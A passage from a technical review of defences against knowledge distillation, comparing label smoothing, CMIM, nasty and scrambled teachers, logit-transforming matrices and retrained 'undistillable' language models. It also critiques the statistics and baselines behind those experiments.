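| Reverse sigmoid (6) | +0.10 to +0.90 | −0.23 to −0.04 |
| Nasty teacher (6) | +0.09 to +1.50 | −0.50 to 0.00 |
| Semantic nasty teacher (4) | +0.06 to +0.52 | −1.16 to −0.04 |
| Stingy teacher (8) | +0.02 to +0.75 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
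| Label smoothing (6) | +0.05 to +0.87 | −0.05 to +0.64 |
| CMIM (8) | −0.28 to −0.03 | +0.09 to +0.91 |

Smoothing and CMIM are the only two that generally made the teacher more accurate, though CMIM's gain of 0.91 points is uncertain. A ResNet-50 trained with CMIM scored 78.72% on CIFAR-100, against 77.81% with ordinary training, but another table in the same paper gives 77.93% for the same network and method, a gain of only 0.12 points.

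Smoothing worsened the teacher's calibration, which accuracy doesn't measure. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it was 9.4% with ordinary training, 11.2% with CMIM and 21.5% with smoothing. A legitimate customer who relies on the probabilities would notice the difference. The owner must choose smoothing or CMIM before training, but can add stingy or perturbed outputs to a finished model.

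### How far to trust the CMIM result

Some differences between passing and failing are tiny. MAD failed on one pair because its best student scored 78.79% against a baseline of 78.76%, and CMIM passed on another because its best student scored 60.58% against a baseline of 60.61%. On four of the six pairs with repeated runs, the CMIM shortfall is smaller than one standard error. A successful defence would produce small shortfalls, but a slightly leaky one could too.

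The noise may be larger than the ± figures indicate. Ye and colleagues checked one close case, a VGG11 student with a CMIM-trained ResNet-50 teacher, by comparing DIST with label smoothing over five random seeds. Label smoothing gave the better student every time, by 0.09 to 0.27 points, which is decent evidence for that pair and method. But the five students trained with label smoothing ranged from 71.53% to 72.28%, with a standard deviation of 0.31, while the main results give ± 0.09 for the same kind of student. The appendix calls its ± figures variances. If they are, 0.09 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.30, which fits the five runs well. The CMIM shortfalls would then all be within two standard errors, and only three of the smoothed teacher's six failures would reach two standard errors.

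A more serious problem is how they chose the baseline. They trained the comparison student with 13 smoothing factors from 0.01 to 0.9 and, according to the appendix, selected the value whose accuracy exceeded that of all the knockoff students. "All" presumably means the students of CMIM teachers, since some students of the other defences beat the baseline. Taken literally, the rule guarantees that CMIM passes whenever any of the 13 values allows it. They could have avoided this by choosing the smoothing factor on separate images before distilling anything.

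The copiers got less tuning than the baseline. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, most methods ran at a single temperature of 4, although the case for CMIM assumes a copier who searches for the best temperature. High-temperature composition ran at one setting, with T = 20, whereas *Distilling the Undistillable* searched 144 combinations of settings on CIFAR-100, with temperatures up to 100. Its ShuffleNetV2 students of nasty teachers reached 72.4% and 74.0% with this attack, while Ye and colleagues got 70.8% from a nasty VGG16. The teachers differ, but a gap of this size suggests Ye and colleagues did not run the attack at full strength. They also left out the attack that averages several networks.

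Ye and colleagues also don't report any student of an undefended teacher, so it is unclear how much there was to protect. In their experiments, smoothing raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.7 points, from 76.05% to 78.76%. When Ma and colleagues distilled an undefended ResNet-50 into ResNet-18, the gain over plain training was 2.2 points. Ye and colleagues' smoothing-trained ResNet-18 was also slightly more accurate than every ResNet-50 teacher in the comparison. For this pair, an undefended teacher might have come close to passing the test. ShuffleNetV2 is a better student for the test, since an undefended ResNet-50 raised it to 74.0% in Ma and colleagues' experiments, compared with the 72.65% that Ye and colleagues got from smoothing.

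The comparison between CMIM and smoothing is more reliable, because both were tested against the same seven methods and the choice of baseline doesn't affect it. The best student of the CMIM teacher was less accurate than the best student of the smoothed teacher on all six pairs, by 0.13 to 0.99 points and by 0.55 on average. Reducing variation within classes therefore seems to remove something useful to copiers that smoothing leaves in place. In *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information*, teachers trained for high CMI produced better students, which also supports a link between this variation and how well students learn.

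Whether CMIM makes a teacher undistillable is much less certain. In a test of the setting ω with VGG16 and ShuffleNetV2, the copier's accuracy was 72.52% at ω = 20 but 72.67% at ω = 2, just above the baseline of 72.65%. Nasty teachers also looked safe until other researchers designed attacks for them, the first within a year. No published attack seems to target CMIM so far. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) has already extended the idea to language models.

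## What changes when the classes are words

The image classifiers in these experiments had at most 1,000 classes. A language model is also a classifier, but its classes are the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns each token a probability of coming next. Each position in the training text is one example, labelled with the token that came next.

The algebra is the same as for images, but the experimental results may not be. In an appendix, Müller and colleagues describe three ways their English-to-German translator differs from an image classifier. They leave distilling translators to future work.

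### Why the image results may not carry over

A few tokens, such as "the" and the comma, make up a large part of English text, whereas the image classes in Müller and colleagues' experiments are balanced. Uniform smoothing gives "the" and a rare surname the same extra probability. Müller and colleagues suggest that unigram label smoothing, which replaces the uniform distribution with the tokens' overall frequencies, might help.

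The number of tokens could also matter. Shen and colleagues found that smoothing raised image accuracy by an average of 0.88 points with 100 ImageNet classes, 0.46 with 500 and 0.16 with 1,000. This trend is a poor guide to language, though, because extending it to 50,000 classes would leave no benefit, whereas smoothing does improve translation models.

The second difference is how well the model fits its training data. Image networks can classify nearly all their training pictures correctly, and that is when smoothing erases information. The translator predicted only about 80% of its training tokens correctly. A teacher like this makes errors on the training set with or without smoothing, and a student may learn from those errors. Müller and colleagues were therefore unsure whether a teacher trained with smoothing or one trained without it would produce the better student.

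The third difference is that the translator had about 30,000 tokens but only 512 dimensions, too few for all the class templates to be equally far apart. The distances could still be fairly similar, because random directions in 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Ideally, all wrong tokens would be equally probable. In a rough calculation with α = 0.1 and randomly placed templates, the typical wrong token's probability is within a factor of about 1.7 of the average for wrong tokens. Training probably uses some of this slack to group words that occur in similar contexts, and a copier could learn from the grouping.

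### A prompt with several good continuations

Suppose the prompt is "She poured herself a cup of", and the next token is "tea" with probability 0.6, "coffee" with 0.3 and "water" with 0.1. Call this distribution q. With K = 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the smoothed loss is minimised by (1−α)q + α/K, which gives about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09 for these three tokens and 0.000002 for each of the other 49,997. Tea is still twice as likely as coffee and six times as likely as water. A copier who knows α can remove the uniform part and recover the original distribution.

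Image teachers give such alternatives little probability because each training picture has one label and the network can fit it. Most long prompts also occur only once in the training text, but a language model usually can't memorise what followed each of them. It has to rely on patterns shared by similar prompts, which continue in different ways, so its best prediction is spread over several tokens. Smoothing leaves this spread almost intact.

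Smoothing hides differences below a threshold of roughly α/K. With α = 0.1, this threshold also falls from 0.01 for ten classes to 0.000002 for 50,000 tokens, so the same amount of smoothing hides much less.

This derivation assumes that the model reaches its optimum. If it is roughly right, smoothing preserves the part of the output that a student most needs. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of distillation in language-model pre-training, found that a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters helped its student most where the next token was hard to predict. Those are the positions with several plausible continuations, and smoothing would preserve the ratios between their probabilities.

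*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* also contrasts distillation with label smoothing applied to the student. It derives a benefit from smoothing proportional to ln V − H, where V is the vocabulary size and H the token's entropy, so smoothing should help most on easy tokens. The paper calls this contrast a definitive refutation of the idea that distillation is regularisation similar to label smoothing. This claim is too strong, because the paper measured only the benefit of distillation and took the benefit of smoothing from the formula.

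### The cost of an even tail

If a copier raises the temperature to T = 2 before removing the 49,997 tiny probabilities, they grow to about 98% of the total, leaving 2% for tea, coffee and water together. Without smoothing, the three drinks in this idealised example would still have all the probability. The copier can avoid the problem by subtracting the even tail first or by staying at T = 1.

*SMolLM* (2026) trained tiny language models to generate molecules, first using a smoothed teacher that produced nearly uniform targets. Distillation from that teacher seemed to help, but the benefit disappeared when the experimenters repeated the runs with an unsmoothed teacher at T = 2. In single runs, a student trained only on the true tokens generated valid molecules 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.9% when the teacher's outputs had half the weight and 89.3% when they had all of it. Mixing nearly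 uniform targets with true labels is close to ordinary label smoothing, so the earlier students may have benefited from smoothed targets and learned little from the teacher.

*Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) measured the effect of an even tail more directly, though with an ordinary teacher. During pre-training, the researchers kept the teacher's probabilities for 50 tokens at each position and divided the remaining probability equally among the other tokens. The student's loss was 2.85, worse than the 2.81 from training on the text without a teacher and the 2.74 from distilling from the full probabilities. On other tasks, the student's average score was 41.2, better than the 40.4 without a teacher.

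The experimenters also tried giving the leftover probability to the true next token. This lowered the loss to 2.76, which they count as 83% of the benefit of full distillation. A copier training from a smoothed teacher could do the same, because anyone training on existing text already has the true next token. The result shows how a copier might work around an evenly spread tail, but not how much smoothing would change the teacher's 50 most likely tokens.

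### Students of smoothed translators

The translation experiments with different temperatures used a form of logit-based distillation in which the student matches the teacher's distribution for each token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this form word-level.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, to translate from English into German and Russian, then distilled them into other Transformers. The smoothed teachers used α = 0.1. The table gives BLEU scores, where higher is better.

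| | German, unsmoothed teacher | German, smoothed teacher | Russian, unsmoothed teacher | Russian, smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher itself | 26.46 | 26.75 | 16.72 | 16.98 |
| Student, T = 1 | 24.91 | 25.09 | 16.14 | 16.20 |
| Student, T = 2 | 23.10 | 23.42 | 14.98 | 15.10 |
| Student, T = 3 | 22.00 | 22.08 | 13.83 | 14.11 |
| Student, T = 64 | 6.56 | 6.46 | 3.61 | 3.59 |

In both languages, students of the smoothed teacher did better at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Over three runs, the German gaps at T = 1 and T = 2 are more than three standard errors from zero, while the gap at T = 3 is about one standard error from zero. At T = 64 the smoothed teacher's students did slightly worse, but every student translated so badly at that temperature that the difference hardly matters.

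This differs from the image results, where smoothing the teacher lowered a ResNet-18 student's score by about three points at T = 2 and T = 3. The table doesn't support systematic diffusion, Chandrasegaran and colleagues' explanation of why smoothed teachers do badly at high temperatures, although they cite the translations as evidence for it. Between T = 1 and T = 3, the German score fell by 3.0 points with the smoothed teacher and by 2.9 with the unsmoothed one, and the Russian score fell by less with the smoothed teacher. High temperatures hurt these students with either teacher, perhaps because the vocabulary is large and any teacher's tail grows when it is softened over thousands of tokens.

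Shen and colleagues had earlier tested the opposite direction, from German to English, also with α = 0.1. Their plotted curves show the smoothed teacher and its student reaching higher BLEU scores than the unsmoothed teacher and its student. They concluded that smoothing "may not suppress" distillation in translation.

These results are discouraging for an owner who wants protection. Smoothing improved the teacher and, slightly, a copier's best student. But the students' gains are no larger than the teachers' (0.17 against 0.29 BLEU in German), so they may simply come from copying a better translator.

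The tables also lack a student trained without a teacher, so we can't tell from them whether either translator is undistillable. Both teacher and student are listed only as a "Transformer". If they are the same size, the smoothed German teacher can stand in for a student trained with label smoothing and no teacher, and it beat every distilled student by at least 1.7 points. Both teachers, including the one with no defence, would then count as undistillable by this method.

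### Stray tokens and decoding

A model that exactly fits the smoothed target puts about 10% of its probability on arbitrary tokens. This matters little when a classifier reports only its top choice. But if a language model samples each token from its probabilities, about one token in ten would be arbitrary, and only one 20-token sentence in eight would contain none.

No provider could sell such text, so decoding, the step that turns probabilities into words, has to exclude the tail. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. It would write "tea" with or without smoothing, because smoothing preserves the order of the tokens. Truncated decoding samples from a shortlist:

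- Keeping the 50 likeliest tokens leaves tea, coffee and water with 47 stray tokens, which would appear about once in 10,000 draws.
- Keeping the smallest set of tokens that holds 90% of the probability leaves only the three drinks. Rescaled to add up to 1, their probabilities are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
- Raising that share to 95% would be a mistake. The shortlist would need some 25,000 stray tokens to reach it, and about one token in 19 would be stray.

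With sensible truncation, smoothing therefore barely changes the text, and a copier who trains on it loses almost nothing. This conclusion also assumes the ideal output, and real models may put less than 10% of the probability on the tail.

One check is to measure perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on the true tokens. If smoothing only multiplied the probability of each true token by 0.9, it would raise perplexity by 11%. For the original Transformer translator, Müller and colleagues cite a perplexity of 4.67 without smoothing and 4.92 with it, a rise of 5%. The loss itself rose by about half the predicted amount. The translator may have put less probability on the tail than the theory requires, or smoothing may have improved its predictions enough to offset part of the increase.

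The calibration results are similar. Taking a tenth off every top probability would make a well-calibrated model underconfident by several points, but Müller and colleagues measured a calibration error of only 1.9 points for the smoothed translator on new text. The unsmoothed translator was overconfident, with an error of 5.6 points, so much of the effect of smoothing was probably to correct that overconfidence. Neither check involves sampled text, and no one has yet measured how often a smoothed model would write a stray token.

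The translation models used beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial translations at each step and returns the best complete one. Beam search almost never reaches the tail, which helps explain how smoothing could improve translations while worsening perplexity. But smoothing affects more than the tail. Raising the temperature of the unsmoothed model improved both its calibration and its BLEU score, though not by enough to match the smoothed one. Smoothing must therefore also have changed which translations ranked highest, and that change helps a copier who trains on the text.

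### Smoothing in current language models

Smoothing seems to be less common in language models than in image classifiers. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) write in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that developers have yet to adopt it widely in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers to teach it to follow instructions. Their remark is weak evidence about commercial models, whose training methods are often secret. If it holds for those models, few of them have the accidental protection that smoothing gave image classifiers.

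Recent interest in smoothing comes from work on calibration. Huang and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models overconfident, and that smoothing with a factor of 0.1 corrected much of this. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a standard set of instructions and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With smoothing, the model's calibration error fell from 5.0 to 1.2 points and its accuracy from 65.1% to 64.6%. For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the error fell from 34.1 to 2.0 points and accuracy from 53.3% to 53.1%.

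*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the same overconfidence after instruction tuning in every language tested, including some that were unlikely to appear in the tuning data. It presents label smoothing as a solution. If developers adopt it, smoothed teachers will become more common, regardless of their owners' views on distillation.

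However, these results provide little evidence about protection against distillation. Huang and colleagues used multiple-choice benchmarks, which can't detect stray tokens in written answers, and they didn't distil any of their models. A well-calibrated teacher can also be very informative. In the drinks example, an unsmoothed model that gave the exact probabilities would be perfectly calibrated and would reveal all of them to a copier.

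Among Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, smoothing clearly improved calibration only in the largest. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the hidden layer, the list of D numbers from which the model computes its logits. If the weights and activations are bounded, the length of the logit vector can grow only in proportion to √D. A model with a small D and a large vocabulary therefore cannot easily concentrate its probability on one token, which leaves little overconfidence for smoothing to correct.

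Gemma 2 2B fits this theory poorly. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and only 2,304 dimensions, yet it was badly overconfident and improved more than the larger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its soft cap on the logits, but by their own formula a cap should make high confidence harder to reach. An owner would do better to measure how smoothing changes a particular model than to predict the change from its dimensions.

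Memory has been another obstacle. Ordinary cross-entropy needs only the true token's logit and a running total over the others, so efficient programs can avoid storing the full table of logits. Smoothing also needs the sum of all the logits, which some of these programs don't support. For a batch of 8,192 tokens with Gemma 2 2B, one standard implementation used 8,000 MB without smoothing and 16,000 MB with it. Huang and colleagues wrote a version that needs 1,164 MB either way, so memory is no longer a good reason to avoid smoothing.

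An owner could instead smooth the probabilities after training, just before releasing them. *FIRST* (2024) tried something similar to correct an overconfident teacher, adjusting the probabilities of its five most likely tokens before distilling it. The paper warns that smoothing may change the order of the top two tokens. For example, if their probabilities are 0.48 and 0.44, taking a fixed 0.05 from the first lowers it to 0.43, below the second. Mixing in the uniform distribution would keep the order, but a copier could then undo the mixture.

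### Language-model students without a teacher

*Label Smoothing in Disguise?* (Sumit, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled students with students trained with label smoothing on Bangla-to-English translation. The student was a Gemma 4 model with about 2 billion parameters. Its teacher was a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model fine-tuned on the same few thousand sentence pairs. The teacher had no defence, and the student saw the teacher's 20 most likely tokens at each position.

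Each student trained for ten passes through the data, in three runs with different random seeds, and was scored from 0 to 1 on how much its words overlapped with the reference translation. The student with plain training overfitted badly, and by the tenth pass its score was 0.044 below that of the version that early stopping would have kept. The distilled student lost only 0.010. Students trained without a teacher, using smoothing factors of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, lost 0.018, 0.017 and 0.009 respectively, so smoothing alone gave most or all of the protection against overfitting that distillation did.

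With early stopping, the teacher provided no clear benefit. The best of four distillation methods scored 0.5220 and the plainly trained student scored 0.5216, a gap much smaller than the differences between runs. The baseline has to include plain training in this case because the test, applied literally, would classify the teacher as distillable: the best distilled student beat all the students trained with smoothing, which scored between about 0.511 and 0.516.

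The quality of the teacher also made little difference to the students. In a separate question-answering experiment with a smaller model, Sumit and colleagues replaced a good teacher with one whose score was 0.29 lower, and the students' scores fell by at most 0.009. They ran this comparison only once, on one task. Still, if students learn so little from an undefended teacher, a smoothed teacher could seem to resist distillation in the same setting even if smoothing gave no protection.

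Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is an extreme case, and *Sparse Logit Sampling* shows that a teacher's probabilities can help in pre-training, where there is far more text. A test of smoothing as a defence for language models would need a similar setting, in which an undefended teacher clearly improves its student, and would compare that teacher with a smoothed but otherwise identical one.

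## Language models whose probabilities or weights are exposed

The case for protecting a language model's probabilities depends first on how much they help a copier who already has the model's text output.

### What the probabilities add to the text

*Sparse Logit Sampling* reports a benefit from distillation over training a student on ordinary text without a teacher. A copier may already have text written by the teacher, so this result doesn't settle how much the teacher's probabilities would add.

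Fang, Zhang and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*. They had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, answer MMLU exam questions with a short explanation, and kept 15,000 correct answers. They then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on this text alone, or on the text together with the teacher's probabilities at every position. With the best of four distillation methods, the probabilities added 1.4 points for the student with 3 billion parameters, 2.7 for the one with 1.5 billion and 1.5 for the one with 0.5 billion. The test has 14,042 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The gains are probably real but modest, and a poor choice of method can cancel them, as one of the four lowered the smallest student's score by almost 4 points.

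The benefit should also depend on the task. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how far small models' predictions diverged from those of larger models in the same families. The average divergence per token was 0.1 to 0.2 nats in mathematics, 0.3 to 0.8 in general-knowledge questions and 0.5 to 1.1 in open-ended writing. In a mathematical solution, most tokens are almost determined by the previous ones, and the two models' predictions differ mainly at the few points where the reasoning could branch. Elsewhere, the student learns little from the probabilities because its own predictions would have been similar.

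An owner might release only the top few probabilities. *Sparse Logit Sampling* proves that a student trained on these alone learns a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution. Suppose the next token is "tea" with probability 0.6, "coffee" with 0.3 and "water" with 0.1, and the owner releases the top two. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.67 and 0.33, so the student overestimates both and learns that "water" never follows. Sampling tokens at random from the full distribution would avoid the bias, because each token appears on average in proportion to its probability. The bias makes the student worse, so releasing fewer probabilities gives the owner some protection, but a copier can still see which continuations the teacher favours.

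No published experiment appears to have trained a general-purpose language model with label smoothing and measured its students. The closest work involves the smoothed translation models of Chandrasegaran and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues, and the molecule generators of *SMolLM*. In work on compressing language models, smoothing is usually applied to the student. *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (2021) lists it among the methods that need no teacher, and *Do Not Blindly Imitate the Teacher* (2023) uses it as a baseline for students of T5, an older family of language models. People trying to protect a language model's probabilities have changed the teacher in other ways.

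### Scrambling the order of the tokens

*Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* (NeurIPS 2025) is about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It assumes the owner has somehow made the weights unmodifiable, so that nobody can retrain the model for misuse. An attacker could still distil it into a new model and modify that one.

The proposed defence, Teacher Scrambling, trains the teacher with a loss that scrambles the rank order of its logits while preserving its task performance. According to the abstract, students distilled from a scrambled teacher do worse than students trained with label smoothing, which is used here as a baseline and not as the defence. The abstract gives no models, datasets or scores, so it supports the claim that some students did worse, but not any estimate of how much worse or how reliably.

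The idea is sensible because an ideal smoothed teacher still ranks "tea" above "coffee" and "coffee" above "water". A copier can bring out the differences by subtracting the uniform part or changing the temperature. Neither operation changes the order, so if the order is wrong, the copier reproduces the error.

Kendall's τ is a measure of how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of items, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and those they put in opposite orders (D), and calculates

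τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

If a model ranks four possible next tokens, from most to least likely, as "tea", "coffee", "water" and "gravel", smoothing preserves that order and Kendall's τ stays at 1. Swapping "coffee" and "gravel" reverses three of the six pairs, which lowers τ to 0. "Tea" is still ranked first, so a model that always writes the most likely token would produce the same text.

In *Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss*, Guan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that students can use the order of a teacher's probabilities. Adding a loss based on τ to several distillation methods for images consistently improved the students. Their explanation is that the usual loss barely corrects a student's mistakes on classes to which the teacher gives a low probability, whereas a ranking loss treats these classes more evenly. The result shows that the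 order is worth hiding, but because the teachers were ordinary image models, it doesn't show that hiding the order will stop a copier.

Scrambling is harder in a language model than in a classifier, because several tokens may be good continuations. If "gravel" took over the probability of "coffee", a model that samples its text would write "gravel" three times in ten. If the owner scrambled only the unlikely tokens that decoding excludes, a copier could discard them too and learn from the correct ratios of "tea", "coffee" and "water". The owner can scramble more likely tokens only if they accept worse sampled text, or if the model is for tasks where only its top choice matters.

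### A matrix that transforms the logits

Fang and colleagues consider an owner who keeps the weights private but releases the logits through an online service. Like Ye and colleagues, they start from conditional mutual information (CMI), here the information that a language model's logits carry about its input once the true next token is known. They leave the model itself unchanged and put a learned matrix M after it, which turns the logits z into

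z' = Mz, where M = E + AB

E is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. A has one row per token in the vocabulary and 32 columns, and B has 32 rows and one column per token. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a full matrix would have 22.5 billion entries, while A and B together have fewer than 10 million.

Fang and colleagues consider CMI intractable to estimate for a language model, so they train the matrix on a substitute. They take a surrogate student, a small model that stands in for the copier's. At each step they calculate g, the direction in which distillation from the original logits would change this student, and g', the direction in which the transformed logits would change it. Then they adjust A and B to reduce

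L = L_CE + λ cos(g, g')

The first term, the cross-entropy with the true token, keeps the teacher accurate. The second is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It starts at 1, when the matrix changes nothing, and ends near −0.2, an angle of about 102 degrees. The transformed logits therefore push the surrogate slightly backwards.

The teachers were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the students were smaller models from the same families. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and the harder MATH-500. The copier tried ordinary distillation and three later variants (AlphaNet, MiniLLM and ABKD), which measure the mismatch between teacher and student differently. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best of the four methods in the last two columns.

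| Test | Student | Text alone | Best with original logits | Best with transformed logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen 3B | 68.39 | 74.07 | 71.65 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B | 58.83 | 63.76 | 58.53 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 0.5B | 36.54 | 41.24 | 37.68 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3B | 46.85 | 48.14 | 42.91 |
| GSM8K | Llama 1B | 25.40 | 25.78 | 23.58 |
| MMLU | Qwen 3B | 59.85 | 61.22 | 59.44 |
| MMLU | Qwen 1.5B | 52.62 | 55.29 | 53.95 |
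| MMLU | Qwen 0.5B | 44.99 | 46.51 | 45.10 |
| MMLU | Llama 3B | 40.09 | 42.71 | 39.58 |
| MMLU | Llama 1B | 31.33 | 33.71 | 30.77 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen 3B | 49.4 | 52.6 | 46.6 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen 1.5B | 31.8 | 34.4 | 29.6 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen 0.5B | 20.8 | 25.8 | 19.8 |

The matrix lowered the accuracy of all 52 distilled students in these tests. In nine of the 13 rows, the copier would have done better training on the text alone. In the other four, the transformed logits still helped, by up to 3.3 points (Qwen 3B on GSM8K). GSM8K has 1,319 test questions and MATH-500 has only 500, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

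These experiments do not use label smoothing, either as a defence or as a baseline. The baseline is plain training on the text. A student trained with label smoothing might do better or worse than that baseline, so even the nine successes do not show that the teacher is undistillable in Yang and Ye's sense.

The results also don't show that the matrix removes information. Fang and colleagues prove that a matrix cannot increase the CMI, but the CMI can stay the same, and it does for any invertible matrix. For example, a matrix that swapped the logits of "tea" and "coffee" would hide nothing from someone who knew about the swap. They also point out that if a teacher's logits contained nothing beyond the label, distillation would be reduced to training on the labels. Many of their students did worse than students trained on the labels alone, so the logits must have misled them, whereas smoothing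 leaves a copier with less to learn.

A copier who suspects the defence could try to undo it. The matrix changes the logits only along 32 fixed directions, the columns of A, for every input. If the copier worked out these directions, they could ignore them and learn from the remaining differences, which the defence leaves unchanged. That would be difficult without any of the original logits, and Fang and colleagues did not test it. Their four methods are standard and do not adjust for the matrix.

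The test students were also closely related to the surrogate. For example, Qwen2.5-3B is the base version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was used as a surrogate. On GSM8K, the matrix lowered scores by an average of 4.5 points for students other than the surrogates and 8.8 points for the surrogates. A less closely related student might lose less. However, logit-based distillation is simplest when teacher and student share a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), which usually means they belong to the same model family.

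On MATH-500, the teacher's accuracy dropped 3.4 points, from 53.8% to 50.4%. Fang and colleagues call this marginal, but the copier could gain only 2.6 to 5.0 points from the logits on that benchmark. The owner would therefore lose about as much accuracy as the defence prevents the copier from gaining.

### Teachers trained to mislead

Zhan and colleagues retrain the teacher itself, using reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They call this calibration, though it has nothing to do with matching a model's confidence to its accuracy. If π_T is the original teacher, π_θ the retrained one and π_C a small model that stands in for the copier's student, training maximises the average of

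R_task − β D(π_θ ‖ π_T) + η D(π_θ ‖ π_C)

R_task rewards good answers. The second term, weighted by β, keeps the model close to the original teacher, and D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The third term moves the teacher towards the small model when η = −1, which makes the teacher easier to learn from, and away from the small model when η = 1, which makes the teacher what Zhan and colleagues call undistillable.

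For an answer s, the reward for divergence is log π_θ(s) − log π_C(s), where π_θ is the teacher and π_C is the small model. If the teacher gives an answer a probability of e^−20 and the small model gives it e^−50, the reward is 30. Training therefore pushes the teacher towards correct answers that a small model would be very unlikely to write. Each model scores the whole answer using its own tokens, so the two need not share a tokenizer.

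The teachers were Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. The students, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token. A copier therefore needs the weights, or a service that scores text the customer submits. The table shows accuracy in per cent on hard problems from BigMath (level 4), on CommonsenseQA and on MMLU-Pro. The column for the original teacher gives the better result from two methods, on-policy distillation and an off-policy method in which the student learns from answers it did not write.

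| Student and test | Original teacher | Retrained teacher | Student before distillation | Student of original teacher | Student of retrained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BigMath | 63.9 | 64.9 | 41.3 | 49.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemma, CommonsenseQA | 78.6 | 79.1 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 27.6 |
| Gemma, MMLU-Pro | 52.8 | 60.8 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 27.5 |
| Qwen, BigMath | 62.5 | 65.1 | 52.6 | 50.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 83.7 | 83.9 | 74.4 | 74.3 | 26.3 |
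| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 65.5 | 68.3 | 29.7 | 45.8 | 12.3 |

These collapses are far larger than anything smoothing has caused. As with nasty teachers, though, the defence can remove only the gain from copying the ordinary teacher. That gain was 16 points for Qwen on MMLU-Pro and 8 for Gemma on BigMath, but there was none on the other two Qwen tests.

The collapse would be easy to notice, because some students repeated the same few words until they reached the length limit. Others reached the right answer, began to check it and changed it to a wrong one. When Zhan and colleagues gave the teacher the same unfinished answers, it kept the right result in 89% to 95% of cases.

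The retrained teachers scored higher than the originals because the training also rewarded correct answers. The teachers trained with η = −1 are a fairer comparison because they had the same rewards for good answers, and they scored 0.2 to 2.3 points higher than the undistillable teachers on these three tests. After retraining on mathematics alone, the undistillable Qwen teacher fell from 65.5% to 48.2% on MMLU-Pro, while the Gemma teacher stayed at about 53%. The claim that such teachers keep their abilities therefore holds for the training tasks, but for only one of the two models outside them.

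It is less clear why the students collapse. Zhan and colleagues argue that retraining amplifies the "traps" that make ordinary distillation fail. One is noise in the tail, where small disagreements over common words such as "the" add up and outweigh the likely tokens. Another is that teachers sometimes give a wrong solution a higher probability than a right one, relative to the student's own probabilities. The second trap became more common in seven of eight comparisons. But the divergence between the student's and the teacher's token probabilities cannot explain the collapse of Qwen's student, because it hardly changed (from 0.208 to 0.207 on BigMath, for example) while the student's accuracy fell by more than half.

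If noise in the probabilities of unlikely tokens does contribute, a copier could reduce it by training only on the most likely tokens, as in top-K distillation. The main experiments compare the students of retrained teachers with students trained by ordinary fine-tuning and by ordinary distillation, on-policy and off-policy. They do not use label smoothing as the defence or as a baseline.

### What a holder of the weights can copy

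All three defences work on the model's outputs. Someone who holds the weights can also read the hidden layers, the lists of numbers that the network computes on the way to its logits, and train a student to reproduce those. If h_t is the teacher's list at some position and h_s the student's, the student can minimise

‖h_t − P h_s‖²

where P is a matrix, learned along with the student, that converts lists of the student's length to the teacher's. The copier has to choose which layers to match, and the positions line up only if both models divide the text into the same tokens. These are matters of cost and convenience, and they don't keep a determined copier out.

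The matrix of Fang and colleagues gives no protection here, because it acts after the last hidden layer. Even if the owner merged it into the output layer, someone with the weights could train a student to match the layer before. Teacher Scrambling could in principle disturb the hidden layers as well, but the scrambled model must still compute the right answer, so its earlier layers must contain the information needed to do that. The Teacher Scrambling abstract covers only information in the order of the logits.

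Label smoothing may do slightly better on this point. In Zhou and colleagues' image experiment, smoothing made a network's frozen activations less useful for a new task. This hinders a copier but falls far short of stopping one, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on a language model.

The experiment also points to a gap in the assumption that weights can be open but unmodifiable, because Zhou and colleagues trained a new final layer on top of the network they tested without changing the network itself. A copier could do the same with a scrambled language model by freezing its hidden layers and training a new output layer on ordinary text. To prevent this, an owner would have to stop people from reading the hidden layers as well as from editing the weights. Anyone who can edit the weights could also try retraining an undistillable teacher with the sign of η reversed.

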